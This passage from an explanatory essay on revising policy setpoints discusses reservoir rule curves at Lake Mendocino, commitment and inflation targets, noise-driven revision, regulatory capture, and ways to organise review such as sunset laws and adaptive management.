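- It records a real cost, such as lost water or staff time, which nobody can produce for free.
- It helps to rule out other causes, such as a faulty sensor or a rule that people didn't follow.
- It allows for the ways in which the present policy may have shaped the evidence.

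All five tests are ways of checking whether another permitted setpoint nearby would have served people better. The evidence from Lake Mendocino does well on them. The water shortage did real harm, the operators had followed the rule curve, and a flexible rule would have stored more water in the replays. The last test was the hardest to meet because the old curve may have prevented some floods, so the modellers also had to check the new rules against storms.

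### The case for leaving a setpoint alone

Sometimes a setpoint is useful because people can rely on it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the classic argument for this in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them becomes the best choice. People foresee this and build anyway. The government makes the best decision at every stage and still ends up with a result it didn't want.

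Central banks face the same problem with inflation. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation matches expectations, and falls by one point for each point that inflation exceeds them. The central bank's loss is 3 for each point of unemployment, plus half the squared distance of inflation from 2 percent.

| What happens | Inflation | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People expect 2 percent and the bank keeps to it | 2% | 5% | 15 |
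| People expect 2 percent and the bank surprises them | 5% | 2% | 10.5 |
| People expect the surprise | 5% | 5% | 19.5 |

The surprise works only until people expect it. After that, the bank has higher inflation and no extra jobs. It would do better if it could bind itself to 2 percent, even though at any moment it would gain by breaking the promise.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, excluded its 2 percent inflation goal from its 2025 framework review. It revised its strategy for reaching the goal, dropping a 2020 plan to let inflation run somewhat above 2 percent after periods below it. Inflation had been above 2 percent for about four years when the review began. Raising the goal then would have looked like changing it to match the results, as the railway did when it lowered its target.

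A review can't find a goal outdated if the goal is outside its scope. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and two colleagues asked whether an inflation target of 4 percent might be better than 2 percent, because it would leave more room to cut interest rates in a crisis. Canada's government and central bank do review the target itself. They renew it about every five years, after research into alternatives, and kept it at 2 percent at each renewal from 1998 to 2021. So a country can review its target without unsettling inflation expectations, at least if it usually decides to keep it.

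The commitment argument applies only where people plan around the setpoint. It applies to inflation targets because wages, loans and rents depend on expected inflation. People don't make long-term commitments based on an office being kept at 22 degrees, so there is little reason to protect that setpoint from revision.

### What can go wrong when revision is easy

Revising a target often can mean reacting to random error. Suppose an office manager asks staff every month what temperature they need. The temperature they need stays the same, but each survey is typically off by 1 degree. The table shows what happens if the manager moves the thermostat all the way to each new answer, half the way, or a tenth of the way. The last column shows how long the thermostat takes to catch up if the temperature staff need suddenly changes by 3 degrees, ignoring survey error.

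| Share of the gap closed each month | Typical error when needs are constant | Months until the gap is below half a degree |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 degree | 1 |
| Half | 0.58 degrees | 3 |
| A tenth | 0.23 degrees | 18 |

A slow response filters out noise but keeps people cold for longer after their needs really change. To choose a speed, the manager has to judge how often such changes happen.

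Extreme years are especially misleading. Lee (1999) points out in *Appraising Adaptive Management* that environmental problems usually attract attention when conditions are at their worst. The next year is likely to be better whatever the manager does, so a useless policy change can look like a success.

People can also manipulate the evidence. If the regulator of the four shops updates its estimate of the competitive price from the costs that they report, each shop has a reason to exaggerate its costs. A setpoint that shifts with the controller's effort has a similar weakness. *Variable setpoint as a relaxing component in physiological control* describes possible mechanisms for such shifts in the body. If a thermostat lowered its setpoint by 1 degree for every 4 extra units of heating, the room would settle at 19.2 degrees instead of 20 after the lodger opened the window. That change is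 useful if the lodger is right that the target is too high, but anyone could cause it by opening a window.

Capture happens when the people a rule is meant to restrain gain control over it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. Rules that are easy to revise give them more chances to do so. If a pollution limit costs a company millions, it can send lawyers to every hearing, while each resident downwind has only a little at stake and may stop coming after the first.

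### Four ways to organise revision

| Arrangement | Speed | Cost | How it can fail or be abused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Depends on the interval | Low for a quick check, high for a full study | Reviewers treat it as a formality or leave out the main question |
| Expiry date | Depends on the interval, but forces a decision | A full decision every time | A good rule lapses, or opponents demand concessions to renew it |
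| Adaptive management | Slow at first, since it needs experiments | High | Those who might lose block the experiment |
| Limits on movement | Fast for small changes, slow for large ones | Low | Many small moves add up, or the limit hides the need for a larger one |

A scheduled review guarantees that someone will look at the setpoint even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. With a ten-year interval, a setpoint that goes out of date at a random moment waits five years on average for its next review. The Corps of Engineers had such a rule, but its districts kept no record of their reviews. In Nguy's simulation, the periodic policy cost the most in all three scenarios in the table. But that policy reset the cut-off completely each time on limited evidence, so the result counts against making large changes based on little data rather than against scheduled reviews, which can end with no change.

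An expiry date means that those who want to keep a rule must act to renew it. Under the Texas sunset law, many state agencies close on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue them. In 2019 the legislature ended its session without renewing the state's plumbing board, and the governor used emergency powers to keep it open. Expiry suits a temporary exemption better than a safety limit, because it matters less if an exemption lapses by accident.

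Adaptive management treats a policy as an experiment. Managers state what they expect to happen, vary the policy, compare the results with those from places where they left it unchanged, and adjust. The ecologist C. S. Holling and his colleagues developed the approach in the 1970s. It could reveal that a setpoint is wrong before a crisis does, because managers try other values.

Lee wrote in 1999 that adaptive management had been more influential as an idea than as a way of learning about ecosystems. Good experiments are slow and expensive, and they can expose managers' mistakes. People who earn their living from the resource may resist or sabotage the experiments. Lee advises starting only after the opposing parties have agreed which questions to answer. He also thinks managers can often act on evidence that makes a conclusion more likely than not, without the 95 percent confidence that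 scientists usually want.

Holling and Sundstrom (2015), in *Adaptive Management, a Personal History*, compare three attempts at adaptive management. In the Florida Everglades, researchers came to understand the wetland well, but the experiments never took place. Four levels of government were involved, and no leader could last through the politics between them. In New Brunswick, where foresters had long fought the spruce budworm, the experiments went ahead and one of the project's partners stayed on to lead them. After a major flood, the small Swedish city of Kristianstad rejected more dikes and drainage in favour of a plan that worked with its wetlands. It too had a respected leader from the beginning. With only three cases, two of which Holling worked on himself, the comparison suggests that leadership matters but can't show how much.

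Limits on how far a setpoint can move let someone make small changes quickly without being able to do much damage at once. A limit on each step isn't enough by itself. In Nguy's simulation, fifty steps of 0.01 could have moved the cut-off from one end of its permitted range to the other. A limit on the total range prevents this, but if the evidence keeps pointing in one direction, the setpoint stops at the edge and the record shows a steady value from then on, however strong the pressure for change becomes.

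Under the new manual at Lake Mendocino, operators can decide within days to keep extra water in the flood space, but keeping more than the permitted amount would require another revision of the manual, which takes longer. If they reached the limit every winter, the storage records would look much the same each year. To tell whether the limit had become outdated, the Corps would also need a record of how much more water operators could have kept based on the forecasts.
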